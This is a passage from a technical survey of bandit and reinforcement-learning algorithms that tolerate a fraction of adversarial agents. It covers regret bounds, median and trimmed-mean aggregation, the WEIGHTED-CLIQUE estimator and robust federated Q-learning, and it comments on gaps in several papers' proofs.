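In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights the learner does not know. A restaurant's list might contain its price, its distance and how spicy its food is. Someone who has tried a few restaurants can predict how good the others are, because the same weights apply to all. If the actions have nothing in common, each needs its own weight, and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit with d actions.

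Mitra and colleagues study L agents that face the same linear bandit, with a finite set of actions and normally distributed noise of variance 1. The agents communicate through a server, and a fraction α < 1/2 of them is adversarial and may send it anything. Leaving out logarithms, an agent that ignores the others can keep its regret to order √(dT), and L honest agents that cooperate can each reach √(dT/L). With adversaries, the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues guarantees each honest agent, with high probability, a regret of order

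(α + 1/√L)√(dT),

provided that T is at least Ld.

The table shows these formulas, without constants, for α = 0.05, d = 10 and a million rounds. An agent working alone has a regret of about 3,160.

| Agents | Regret per agent, all honest | Regret per honest agent, 5 percent adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 316 | 474 |
| 400 | 158 | 316 |
| 1,600 | 79 | 237 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 190 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 168 |

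With 400 agents, α and 1/√L are both 0.05. The 20 adversaries double the regret of the other agents, but it is still only a tenth of what they would have alone. With more than 400 agents, most of the regret comes from the α term, and adding agents cannot bring the regret below 158. L = 1/α² is also the threshold at which recruiting more users stops helping a site that estimates a single click rate.

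### Eliminating actions by their median

The algorithm works in phases and keeps a list of actions that could still be the best. In each phase, the server picks a small set of these actions and decides how often to try each, so that the results give good estimates for the whole list. Every agent carries out the same trials, fits the d weights to its own rewards and reports the weights. For each action on the list, the server takes the median of the rewards that the agents' weights predict. It then drops every action whose median is too far below the highest. The allowed gap is proportional to 1 + α√L and halves each phase. Each agent reports once per phase, so its number of reports grows only with log(LT).

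The median keeps the effect of adversaries proportional to α. If 20 of 400 agents report extremely low weights, the median falls from the middle of the honest predictions to about their 47th percentile. For normally distributed predictions, this is a shift of 0.066 standard deviations. The server does not first combine the reports into one robust estimate of the weights because this can multiply the regret by another √d, as Mitra and colleagues explain.

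### The lower bound on regret

Their lower bound uses the symmetric pair of worlds from the two-headline problem, but with normally distributed rewards instead of clicks. The first action has the same mean reward in both worlds, and the second is worse by δ/2 in one and better by δ/2 in the other.

Mitra and colleagues choose δ so that an honest agent's T rewards for the second action have distributions exactly α/(1 − α) apart in total variation, the most that adversaries can hide. For T normal rewards with variance 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worlds is Tδ²/2. Pinsker's inequality then gives

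α/(1 − α) ≤ √(Tδ²/4), so δ ≥ 2α/((1 − α)√T).

Adversaries report the first action's rewards truthfully and use prepared lists of T false rewards for the second. The server's data then have the same distribution in both worlds, even if the server also sees rewards for actions that the agents did not take.

Each wrong choice adds δ/2 to the regret. Since the server's choices cannot depend on which world it is in, the expected numbers of wrong rounds in the two worlds add up to T. The two regrets therefore add up to Tδ/2, which is at least α√T, so the larger of them is at least α√T/2.

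Mitra and colleagues give a slightly longer proof using the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and get a bound of α√T/8. Their theorem states the bound as cα√T with c greater than 1, but the proof does not establish a constant that large. For α = 0.05 and a million rounds, α√T/8 is about 6, while the direct count gives 25.

The proof makes each agent adversarial independently with probability α and covers only algorithms that give all agents the same action in each round. The second restriction is easy to remove. An honest agent that chooses its own actions can also use its own rewards, which it knows are genuine. The distributions of these rewards in the two worlds differ by α/(1 − α), so the expected number of rounds in which the agent chooses wrongly, summed over the two worlds, is at least T(1 − α/(1 − α)) instead of T. For α = 0.05, this lowers the bound by about 5 percent.

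### Whether the cost of adversaries grows with d

The upper bound contains the term α√(dT), but the lower bound is only of order α√T. For d = 100, these differ by a factor of ten even before constants and logarithms. Mitra and colleagues leave open which bound is tight, since the proof of the lower bound uses only two actions and so cannot show how the regret depends on d.

For d unrelated actions, the constructions for contextual bandits give most of the answer, and it depends on whether all agents must act alike. Suppose they must, and rewards are 0 or 1. In the construction of Kwon and colleagues, adversaries can disguise an action that is better than the others by ε for about α²/(ε² log L) tries. Since the server has to guess among d actions, using up these tries takes on the order of

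T = dα²/(ε² log L)

rounds, and the agents lose ε in nearly all of them. Their regret is then of order α√(dT/log L), so the factor √d is necessary for such algorithms, apart from the logarithm.

If agents may take different actions, the server can assign each agent one randomly chosen action for a whole phase, instead of having each agent divide the phase among d actions. The method that shows each user a single headline does the same. This shrinks the error that adversaries cause in each estimate by a factor of √d and reduces the adversaries' contribution to regret to order α√T. It requires on the order of d/α² agents, again up to logarithms, because each action must be assigned to enough of them.

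The question remains open when many actions share a few weights. The server has to combine estimates from several actions to predict another action's value, and the errors adversaries cause in these estimates can add up.

### From regret to interactions per user

An algorithm with low regret also yields a good policy. If an agent picks one of the T rounds at random and repeats the action it took then, its expected loss is the regret divided by T. For the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues, this average loss falls to ε after on the order of

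d(α + 1/√L)²/ε²

interactions per agent. With α = 0.05, L = 400, d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 100,000 interactions, compared with 10 million for an agent on its own. The condition T ≥ Ld must still hold. For these values of α and L, it limits the conversion to ε of at most 0.005.

In the other direction, a regret of α√T is an average loss of α/√T, which equals ε when

T = α²/ε².

This number of interactions per user also appears in the bounds for click rates and for two headlines. It is 2,500 for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.001.

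A lower bound on regret does not by itself prove that an agent needs this many interactions to find a good policy, because the agent can incur large regret while it experiments and still end up with a good policy. Suppose it finds an ε-optimal policy after n interactions and follows it from then on. If the regret in one round is at most G, its regret over T rounds is at most nG + εT. This must be at least the lower bound of α√T/2, and choosing T to make the resulting bound on n as large as possible gives n ≥ α²/(16εG). If the regret in a single round can be as large as 1, then G = 1 and the bound is only of order α²/ε, which is smaller than α²/ε² by a factor of 1/ε.

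The hard pair of worlds implies more than the regret bound derived from it. No choice there has regret above δ/2, which is of order ε, so G cancels the missing factor. This only recovers the α²/ε² bound already proved for two headlines, and it does not show how the number grows with contexts or actions.

Mitra and colleagues also extend their algorithm to contextual bandits, where the lists of numbers change from round to round, with regret of the same order. A contextual bandit with S contexts and A unrelated actions has d = SA, so for many agents the regret bound converts to about SAα²/ε² interactions each. This is more than the min(S, A) · α²/ε² of Kwon and colleagues. In Mitra and colleagues' model, all agents see the same context and take the same action at the same time, so each agent spreads its rounds over all SA combinations.

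### Agents that exchange recommendations

A network has no server, so each agent hears only from its neighbours. Researchers usually state regret in this setting for a fixed gap Δ between the best action and the others. The hard pair above does not have a fixed gap, because δ shrinks as T grows. With a fixed gap, an agent can eventually identify the best action, so its regret grows only with log T. An agent working alone has to try each of A actions about log(T)/Δ² times, losing Δ per try, so its regret is of order A log(T)/Δ.

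Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider agents who exchange only recommendations and can all contact one another. Each of the (1 − α)L honest agents permanently explores its own share of the actions, and together these shares cover all the actions. From time to time, an agent asks another agent, chosen at random, which action it considers best, and tries that action too. Once the agent whose share contains the best action has recognised it, the recommendation spreads, and the others no longer need to explore actions outside their own shares.

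Adversarial agents control only their recommendations, not honest agents' rewards, so a bad recommendation wastes some rounds but does not distort any estimate. Vial and colleagues prove that a single adversary recommending random actions can still cancel the benefit of collaboration in an earlier algorithm, where agents try every action recommended to them. Over time, the adversary recommends every bad action to every agent, and regret returns to order A log(T)/Δ however many honest agents there are.

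Their remedy is to block agents for longer and longer periods. If an action recommended at time t does badly, the recommender is ignored until about t², and after another bad recommendation at that point until t⁴. Vial and colleagues compare this to the rules of the website Stack Exchange, which suggest suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations. Honest agents also make mistakes early on, when they have seen few rewards, but these mistakes lead only to short blocks. In the long run, each adversary can make an honest agent test only a fixed number of bad actions, and regret is of order

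(αL + A/((1 − α)L)) · log(T)/Δ.

With 10,000 actions and 400 agents, 20 of them adversarial, the factor in brackets is about 46, compared with 10,000 for an agent learning alone. Cooperation helps as long as there are somewhat fewer adversaries than actions, even if most agents are adversarial. For example, ten honest agents among 1,000 adversaries still reduce the factor from 10,000 to 2,000, because each honest agent can check the information it receives against its own rewards.

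However, the guarantee gets worse in large groups if the corrupted fraction stays the same. For 40,000 agents with α = 0.05, the factor rises from 46 to 2,000. Vial and colleagues suspect but do not prove that regret has to grow in proportion to the number of adversaries, since adversaries can behave honestly until late in the process. Agents in a large population could limit the damage by forming random groups of a few hundred.

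### When honest agents block each other

The same blocking rule can fail when agents can contact only some of the others. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) gives an example in which the honest agents form a line and one adversary is a neighbour of them all. The adversary chooses recommendations that make honest agents repeatedly block each other. Knowledge of the best action then takes on the order of exp(exp(H/3)) rounds to reach the far end of a line of H honest agents. For 12 honest agents, that is about 5 × 10²³ rounds, ignoring constants, and the last agent incurs regret in almost all of them.

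Under the new rule, an agent blocks a neighbour for a bad recommendation only if its own estimate of the best action has not changed recently. If that estimate is still changing, the recommendation may look bad because the agent's own estimates are wrong. With this rule, αL in the regret formula shrinks to the number of adversaries among the agent's neighbours, and adversaries elsewhere in the network do not affect its long-run regret.

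An agent with only one honest neighbour can still benefit if a chain of honest agents connects it to every other honest agent and it has few adversarial neighbours compared with A. In simulations on random networks where each pair of agents was linked with probability 1/4, agents using the old rule sometimes did worse than agents learning alone.

### Agents that exchange reward estimates

Agents learn faster if they share average rewards as well as recommendations, but averages are harder to check than recommendations. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Zhu, Koppel and colleagues (2023) allow Byzantine adversaries, which can send any averages and any numbers of tries, including different ones to different neighbours. Each agent has at most f Byzantine neighbours and knows f.

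For each action, an agent first ignores neighbours who report trying it far fewer times than the agent has. It then discards the f highest and f lowest of the remaining average rewards and combines the rest with its own. Zhu and colleagues prove a better bound on total regret than for agents learning alone if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, of whom at most f are dishonest. The agent that has tried an action least often ignores none of its honest neighbours, of whom there are at least 2f + 1, so at least one average is left after it discards 2f.

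The proven gain is modest. If B averages from neighbours survive, the leading term of the regret bound is that of a lone agent multiplied by at least

1/4 + 1/(4(B + 1)) + 1/(B + 1)².

This is 0.625 for one surviving average and never falls below 0.25, even with thousands of honest neighbours.

Zhu and colleagues also state a lower bound, but it contains an error. It bounds the ratio of regret to log T from below by a quantity that itself grows with log T, so regret would have to grow as log² T, which contradicts the paper's own upper bound. Without the extra logarithm, the bound for an agent with N neighbours is of order log(T)/(N − 2f + 1). The proof counts the reports that remain after an agent discards 2f of them. The bound therefore applies to algorithms that discard this many reports and does not rule out lower regret for a method that uses more of them.

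Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, aim for a gain that grows with the number of neighbours. They study two adversaries. One has a limited budget C for changing the rewards that agents observe, as in the model of corrupted rounds. If it reaches no more than a known fraction α < 1/2 of each agent's neighbours, the regret bound does not depend on C at all. The other consists of Byzantine agents, again at most a fraction α of any honest agent's neighbours. If every neighbourhood contains v agents, the regret bound in this case is of order

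A log²(LT)/((1 − 2α)vΔ).

Because of the squared logarithm, cooperation helps only in fairly large neighbourhoods. Ignoring constants, with α = 0.05, 400 agents and a million rounds, v must exceed about 32 before the bound falls below A log(T)/Δ. In a small test network with two Byzantine agents, Hu and colleagues found that agents running a good algorithm alone did about as well as cooperating ones. They expect cooperation to have a clearer advantage in larger networks.

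In very large networks, however, the bound conflicts with the lower bound from the symmetric pair. If all agents are linked to each other, v equals L, and the formula falls towards zero as L grows. But when the gap is Δ, adversaries can hide for about α²/(4Δ²) rounds which of two actions is better. Honest agents then lose on the order of α²/Δ in one of the two worlds, however many of them there are. For α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the formula drops below this loss at about 280,000 agents, again ignoring constants.

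The likely cause is a step in the proof where Hu and colleagues write the trimmed average as a weighted average of honest reports and then appear to treat the weights as fixed. The weights depend on which honest reports the agent discards, which adversaries can influence by placing their own reports near one end. Zhu and colleagues take the same step, so the constants in their upper bound may also be too optimistic.

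The analysis of the median algorithm by Mitra and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows for a shift proportional to α. For a fixed gap, their elimination rule gives regret of order d(α + 1/√L)² log(T)/Δ. With α = 0.05, this is a hundredth of the corresponding bound for a single agent when L is 400, and it approaches one four-hundredth of that bound as L grows.

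## Reinforcement learning when agents hold unequal amounts of data

The bounds so far assume that all users supply about the same number of rewards. In a Markov decision process, even agents that act equally often rarely gather equal amounts of data about each state, because the states an agent reaches depend on its earlier actions and on chance. For example, if several schools teach the same language course, each to its own students, a school with few advanced students has hardly any data on which exercises suit them.

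*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies L agents that explore identical copies of one Markov decision process and report to a server. A fraction α of the agents is adversarial and can report anything, including any number of visits to a state. The process has S states and A actions. Each episode starts in the same state and lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

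The server's basic task is to estimate a mean from batches of different sizes. Agent j sends n_j samples, where n_j can be zero or arbitrarily large, and the honest agents all draw their samples from one distribution with mean μ. This distribution must be sub-Gaussian with a known parameter σ, which is ½ for clicks and other rewards of 0 or 1.

### What the best-supplied agents cannot settle

Suppose 100 agents report how often students solve a certain exercise, and ten of them are adversarial. Ten of the honest agents have unlimited data, which show a rate of 0.5. The ten adversaries also send unlimited data, but theirs fit a rate of 0.5056. The server can detect that one of these groups is lying, but not which one, because the groups are equally large and each group's data are consistent.

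The server can use only the other 80 agents' data to decide between the two groups. If these agents have 100 samples each, the average of their 8,000 samples has a standard deviation of 0.0056, which is as large as the difference between the two rates. A server that chooses the group closer to this average picks the wrong one about 31 percent of the time.

Adversaries cannot do more damage just by claiming a rate of 0.6. The 80 agents' average would almost certainly be close to 0.5, so the server could identify the trustworthy group and determine the exact rate.

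Theorem A.1 of Chen and colleagues generalises this example. Let N be the total number of samples in the smallest (1 − 2α)L honest batches. For some distribution, every estimator has an error of at least order 1/√N, even if the server knows that some of the batches are honest.

The proof compares two worlds. Honest samples are flips of a fair coin in one and of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + η in the other, where η = 1/(2√N). The agents with the smallest (1 − 2α)L honest batches are known to be honest. The remaining 2αL agents form two equal groups, one returning fair flips and the other biased flips. In each world, the group whose flips match that world's coin is honest and the other is adversarial. Data from these two groups is therefore the same in both worlds, however large their batches are, so only the N flips from the agents known to be honest can distinguish the worlds.

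Chen and colleagues use earlier results about testing whether a coin is fair to conclude that N flips are too few. Pinsker's inequality also gives an explicit constant for the lower bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worlds is about 2η² per flip, or ½ for N flips, so the total variation distance is at most about ½ and every test errs with probability at least about ¼ in one of the worlds. An estimate within η/2 of the true mean would identify the world, so in at least one world the estimation error is at least η/2 = 1/(4√N) with probability at least about ¼. In the example, this error is 0.0028.

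To reach accuracy ε, the honest agents with less data must therefore hold on the order of 1/ε² samples between them, no matter how much data the others have. The theorem is weak when batches are equal, because the proof assumes the server knows which of the smaller batches to trust. If every agent has n samples, N is (1 − 2α)Ln, and the bound falls to zero as L grows. The bound of order α/√n for equal batches, which Jain and Orlitsky call the adversarial batch lower bound, does not shrink as L grows.

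### The WEIGHTED-CLIQUE estimator

Chen and colleagues' estimator, WEIGHTED-CLIQUE, works for any mix of batch sizes, as long as α is below ½ and at least 2αL + 1 agents send some data. It has four steps:

1. The server finds the (2αL + 1)-th largest batch size, n_cut, and treats every larger batch as if it had only n_cut samples. The capped size of agent j's batch is ñ_j.
2. For each agent, it forms an interval of half-width σ√(2 log(2L/δ)/ñ_j) around the agent's average. An agent with no data gets an interval that contains every number.
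3. It finds the largest set of agents whose intervals all share a point.
4. It averages these agents' means, weighting each by ñ_j.

The name comes from the third step. In a graph that links agents whose intervals overlap, the set is the largest clique, a group in which all agents are linked to each other. Finding the largest clique is hard in general graphs, but for intervals the server only has to sort the endpoints and scan through them.

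The tie in the example explains where the cap is set. Ten adversaries can match ten honest agents among the 20 largest batches, but any 21 agents include at least 11 honest ones. The 21st batch can therefore break the tie, but only as precisely as its data allow.

Let M be the sum of all capped sizes. Theorem 3.2 bounds the error of the estimate by

2σ√(2 log(2/δ)) / √M + 8αL√n_cut · σ√(2 log(2L/δ)) / M.

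Chen and colleagues state that this bound holds with probability 1 − δ, but their proof gives 1 − 2δ. The first term is the usual sampling error from M samples, and the second is the error adversaries can add.

The proof starts from the fact that all honest agents' intervals probably contain μ. When they do, they share a point, so the largest set of overlapping intervals has at least (1 − α)L members and leaves out at most αL agents. At least 2αL + 1 agents have capped size n_cut, so more than αL of them remain in the set, which therefore keeps at least half of M. At least αL + 1 of the agents with capped size n_cut are honest, so at least one of those honest agents is in the set. The interval of any adversary in the set must overlap this honest agent's short interval, so the adversary's average can be off by at most a few times σ/√n_cut, plus the half-width of its own interval.

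An adversary with a small batch has a wide interval and can report a larger error, but it gets less weight. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, each adversary adds at most 3σ√n_cut to the weighted sum of errors, and each honest agent that the server wrongly drops adds at most σ√n_cut. There are at most αL of each, so the total is at most 4αLσ√n_cut. The divisor is at least M/2, which gives the factor of 8.

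If all batches have n samples, n_cut is n and M is Ln, so the error is of order

(σ/√n)(α√(log L) + 1/√L).

Up to logarithms, this is the lower bound for equal batches, α/√n, plus the chance error of pooled data. However, the constants are large. In the example with 100 agents, where n_cut is 100 and M is 10,000, the guaranteed error for δ = 0.05 is 0.19, while Theorem A.1 rules out only errors below 0.0028.

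### Where capping helps and where it goes too far

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in the published version of the paper, give an example in which the trimmed mean performs poorly because batch sizes are uneven. Of L agents, 3αL have large batches of n* samples each, and the rest have one sample each. The samples are normally distributed with variance 1. A trimmed mean of the agents' averages gives every agent the same weight, so its error is of order α + 1/√L, which is 0.2 for 100 agents and α = 0.1. The weighted estimator's error is of order 1/√n* or less, which is 0.01 if the 30 large batches have 10,000 samples each.

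In this version, the estimator is called COW, for "clique-overweight". It uses the full batch sizes for the intervals and caps only the weights, but the error bound is the same.

Capping batches at n_cut does not always give the lowest error bound. Suppose there are a million agents, α is 0.001, and 3,000 agents have 100 samples each while the rest have one. Then n_cut is 100 and M is about 1.3 million. Without constants and logarithms, the error bound is about 0.009, nearly all of it because adversaries may be among the agents with large batches. If the server capped all batches at one sample, the bound would be α + 1/√L, or 0.002. The proof works for any cap up to n_cut, so the server could compare several caps and use the one with the lowest bound.

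Chen and colleagues leave open what the best possible error is for arbitrary batch sizes. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) solves a related problem, in which each sample has its own known probability λ of being corrupt. If an honest coin lands heads with probability ½ + γ, an adversary can make a flip look fair whenever (1 − λ)(½ + γ) ≤ ½, or equivalently λ ≥ 2γ/(1 + 2γ), so such samples cannot help detect the bias. The paper's estimator for bounded distributions therefore ignores samples with very high λ and gives the others less weight as λ increases. Similarly, in the proof of Theorem A.1, each of the 2αL largest batches is as likely to be adversarial as honest, so none of them helps distinguish the two worlds.

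### Online learning with a common policy

Chen and colleagues' online algorithm, BYZAN-UCBVI, adapts the standard method UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). The server plans backwards from the last step of an episode. When it reaches step h, it already has an estimate V of the reward an agent can still collect from each state at step h + 1. The value of an action at step h is the mean of r + V(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Each agent averages this quantity over its own visits and sends the server the average and the number of visits. The server combines the averages with WEIGHTED-CLIQUE, adds the error bound as a bonus, and chooses the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for rarely tried actions, which leads the agents to explore them.

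All honest agents follow the same policy until the server updates it. If the server sent a few specialists to each state instead, 2αL or fewer agents might have data on that state. WEIGHTED-CLIQUE would then have no estimate to offer, however many visits the specialists had made. With a common policy, the numbers of visits differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no honest agent has more than twice as many visits as another to any combination of state, action and step that the honest agents have visited at least

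400L log(2LKSAH/δ)

times in total, where K is the number of episodes. For 100 agents, a tenth of them adversarial, a million episodes, 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, this is about 12,600 visits per honest agent.

An agent asks for a new policy when one of its visit counts has doubled since the last update. A count can double at most log₂ K times, so an honest agent sends at most SAH log₂ K requests. The server ignores requests beyond that number, which stops adversaries from forcing constant updates. Agents send only averages and counts, so their raw data stay private. The limit on updates has little effect in the example above, where it allows 950,000 updates in a million episodes, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

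### The regret bound and the meaning of "near-optimal"

Theorem 5.2 bounds the total regret of all honest agents over K episodes. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, it is of order

(1 + α√L) · H²S√(ALK),

up to logarithms. The theorem requires α to be at most (1 − 1/L)/3. Adversaries may report no visits at all, so the honest agents alone must number at least 2αL + 1.

Dividing by the number of honest agents gives a regret of order (α + 1/√L)H²S√(AK) each, with the same dependence on α and L as in Mitra and colleagues' bound for linear bandits. The average loss per episode falls to ε after on the order of

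(α + 1/√L)² · H⁴S²A/ε²

episodes per agent.

Chen and colleagues call this regret near-optimal by comparing it with learning from honest data. They cite Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) to show that regret of order √(LK) is unavoidable even without adversaries. Their own bound also grows as √(LK) when α is at most 1/√L. This allows ten adversaries among 100 agents, but only 100 among 10,000, or one percent.

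With a larger corrupted fraction, the upper bound grows as αL√K. Chen and colleagues give no matching lower bound, but one follows from the argument for two actions. A Markov decision process with one state and one step is an ordinary bandit, where adversaries can force regret of order α√K on each honest agent, or αL√K in total. The upper bound's dependence on α, L and K is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

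The comparison does not cover the other factors. The regret bound grows as S, while the best possible regret on honest data grows as √S. The extra √S arises because the server computes V from the same data it uses to evaluate actions, so the error bound must hold for every V the server might compute. Chen and colleagues check the bound on a grid of possible functions, and the size of this grid grows exponentially with S. A variant of WEIGHTED-CLIQUE that tolerates slightly altered samples covers the functions in between. Requiring the bound to hold for the whole grid multiplies the squared error by about S.

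### Offline learning from existing records

In the offline setting, the server has a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Agent j supplies K_j episodes of data, and honest agents may have visited states in very different proportions. BYZAN-PEVI (PEVI stands for pessimistic value iteration) plans backwards in the same way but subtracts the error bound instead of adding it, so the resulting policy avoids actions that look good only because there are few records of them.

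Theorem 6.5 compares this policy with any fixed policy, which could be the best one. For α below ⅓ and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

2Hp₀ + O( √(κ·κ_even) · H²√S · (1 + α√L)/√K_total ),

up to logarithms, where K_total is the sum of K_j over honest agents. The other three quantities describe how well the honest data cover the comparison policy:

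- p₀ is the expected number of steps per episode at which the comparison policy reaches a state and takes an action that at most 2αL honest agents have tried there. More records from the same few agents do not reduce this term.
- κ compares how often the comparison policy visits a state with how often the honest data contain that state together with the policy's action. If the policy reaches a state in 20 percent of episodes but only 2 percent of the data cover it, κ is at least 10.
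- κ_even measures how unevenly the visits are spread over honest agents. It is 1 if they all have the same number of visits to each relevant state and action.

Suppose 90 of 100 agents are honest, and 89 of these have visited a state once each while the last has visited it 900 times. The last agent raises the total number of visits from about 90 to 989, but the server caps its batch at one visit, so κ_even rises to about 11. If the number of episodes grows by the same factor, the two changes cancel, and the extra records do not improve the guarantee.

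When all agents supply K episodes with equal coverage, the second part of the bound becomes

√κ · H²√S · (α + 1/√L)/√K.

It goes to zero as the agents supply more episodes, even if α stays the same. Chen and colleagues give no lower bound for the offline problem to show how close this rate is to the best possible.

The result depends on knowing which agent supplied which record. *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who can alter a fraction α of all records, wherever they come from. It proves that in linear Markov decision processes, where d features determine rewards and transitions, a loss of order dα is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the adversary changes only the rewards.

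## Federated Q-learning with adversarial agents

Many decision processes have no fixed last step. For these, reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-values satisfy the equation

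Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ],

where R(s, a) is the mean reward and s′ the random next state. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates and uses this equation to correct them. Suppose a language school's estimate for an exercise is 7, the student rates it 0.4, and the highest estimate at the student's next level is 8. The equation gives a target of 0.4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6, so the school moves its estimate part of the way from 7 to 7.6.

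In federated Q-learning, L agents explore copies of the same process and send summaries of their data to a server. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) lets a fraction α of the agents send arbitrary messages and proves upper and lower bounds on the largest error in any Q-value.

### Averaging before trimming

A single target is noisy because it depends on one reward and one random next state. If each agent sent the server one target at a time, honest reports would vary widely, and adversaries could hide among them in every round. The error from corruption would then stay of order α no matter how long the agents continued.

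Maity and Mitra therefore divide each agent's T samples into K rounds and freeze the server's table during each round. An honest agent computes a target from the frozen table at every step and averages its targets for each state-action pair. At the end of the round, the server takes a trimmed mean of the agents' averages for each pair and updates the table once. Because the table is fixed during a round, all honest averages for a pair estimate the same number and get closer together as the round gets longer.

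Let λ be the frequency with which agents visit the least visited pair. (If agents differ, λ is the lowest such frequency among them.) Leaving out logarithms, the error in the Q-values is, with high probability, of order

(1/√L + α) / ( (1 − γ)^(5/2) · √(λT) )

for rewards between −1 and 1. As in the regret bounds, more agents reduce only the chance error, 1/√L, while more samples per agent also reduce the effect of adversaries.

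The power of 1 − γ has three sources. Targets can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the errors in their averages scale with this number. Errors also carry over from one round to the next, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Finally, the algorithm needs about log(LT)/(1 − γ) rounds to remove the error in the initial table. Splitting the samples across these rounds adds a factor of 1/√(1 − γ).

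An earlier conference paper, Maity and Mitra (2026), *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, has √α in place of α. In that paper, the server divides the agents into groups, averages the reports in each group and takes the median of these averages. Each group can have at most about 1/(2α) members if most groups are to be free of adversaries. Averages over groups of this size vary about √α times as much as single reports, and adversaries can shift the median by a similar amount. For α = 0.01, replacing √α with α reduces the error from corruption by a factor of ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

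The proof of the new theorem requires α to be below 1/16, although Maity and Mitra allow any α below one half. The two cut-offs of the trimmed mean lie a fraction of at least 8α from either end of the ordered reports, so they meet in the middle at α = 1/16 and cross for larger α. The theorem also requires a lot of data. With 10 states, 5 actions, equally frequent visits, γ = 0.9, 10,000 agents and a failure probability of 0.05, it applies only when each agent has at least about 47 million samples.

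### Simulations and dependent data

Maity and Mitra test the algorithm on four small games from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid, increasing the number of agents from 1,600 to 4,800 reduces the error from about 0.21 to 0.10 when one in 400 agents is adversarial. In all four games, 4,800 agents have a lower error when one percent of them are adversarial than 1,600 agents that are all honest. These tests do not reach the point where more agents stop helping, because α is at most 0.01 and 1/√L is at least 0.014, so chance contributes more to the bound than corruption does.

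The main theorem assumes that each sample starts from an independently drawn state, but on an agent's actual path each state depends on the one before. Maity and Mitra extend the proof to such paths by having agents keep only every τ-th step, with τ large enough to make the remaining steps almost independent. This multiplies the required number of steps by τ. In a six-state test problem, their formula gives τ = 140. With 8,400 steps per agent, the error is about 0.02 if agents use every step and about 5 if they keep one in 140, because only 60 steps remain.

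### A limit with one state and one action

For the lower bound, Maity and Mitra use a process with one state and one action, so only the reward is random. Honest rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and mean μ₁ in one world and μ₂ in the other. For mean reward μ and discount factor γ, the Q-value is the expected discounted total reward, μ/(1 − γ).

As in the regret bound for linear bandits, they choose the means so that the distributions of an honest agent's T rewards are as far apart as adversaries can hide. The same calculation with Pinsker's inequality gives

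|μ₂ − μ₁| ≥ 2ασ/√T.

The Q-values then differ by at least 2ασ/((1 − γ)√T). With suitable lists of false rewards, adversaries make the agents' reports identically distributed in both worlds, even though the server sees every reward instead of a summary. Any estimate is off by at least half the difference in one of the worlds, so an error of

ασ / ((1 − γ)√T)

is unavoidable for any number of agents.

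Maity and Mitra use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to show that such an error occurs with probability at least ¼ in one of the worlds. The probability is in fact at least ½, because the data have the same distribution in both worlds and no estimate can be close to both Q-values.

In this small problem, a server with many agents can reach the limit exactly by taking the median of the agents' average rewards. Replacing Pinsker's inequality with an exact calculation shows that adversaries can move the median by at most half the largest difference they can hide.

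### The gaps in γ and λ

The lower bound contains 1/(1 − γ), while the upper bound contains (1 − γ)^(−5/2). For γ = 0.9, these terms differ by a factor of about 32 in the error, or 1,000 in the number of samples. The upper bound also contains logarithms and the visit frequency λ, which does not appear in the lower bound.

In their main text, Maity and Mitra only conjecture that λ belongs in the lower bound and describe the proof as ongoing work. However, their appendix contains a complete proof. It adds a second action with a mean reward of zero in both worlds. Agents try the original action with frequency λ, which is at most ½, and the second action the rest of the time. Both actions lead back to the same state. Only the share λ of the samples now carries information about which world is the true one, so the divergence shrinks by this factor and adversaries can hide a larger difference.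 The unavoidable error becomes of order

ασ / ((1 − γ)√(λT)).

This settles how the corruption term depends on λ when agents explore in a fixed way. If the server could tell every agent to concentrate on the rare action, the original bound without λ would apply.

The table gives the samples per agent needed to estimate all Q-values to within ε = 0.01, for α = 0.05, γ = 0.9, 50 equally frequent state-action pairs and a very large number of agents. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

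| Result | Samples per agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, one action | α²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | 2,500 |
| Lower bound with visit frequency | α²/((1 − γ)²λε²) | 125,000 |
| Upper bound | α²/((1 − γ)⁵λε²) | 125,000,000 |

### From values to policies

The first lower bound uses a problem with only one action, so the only policy is optimal in both worlds. The bound therefore limits how well a server can estimate a value but does not make any decision harder. The version with λ has two actions, but Maity and Mitra make both μ₁ and μ₂ positive, so the original action is better in both worlds and a server can correctly recommend it without any data.

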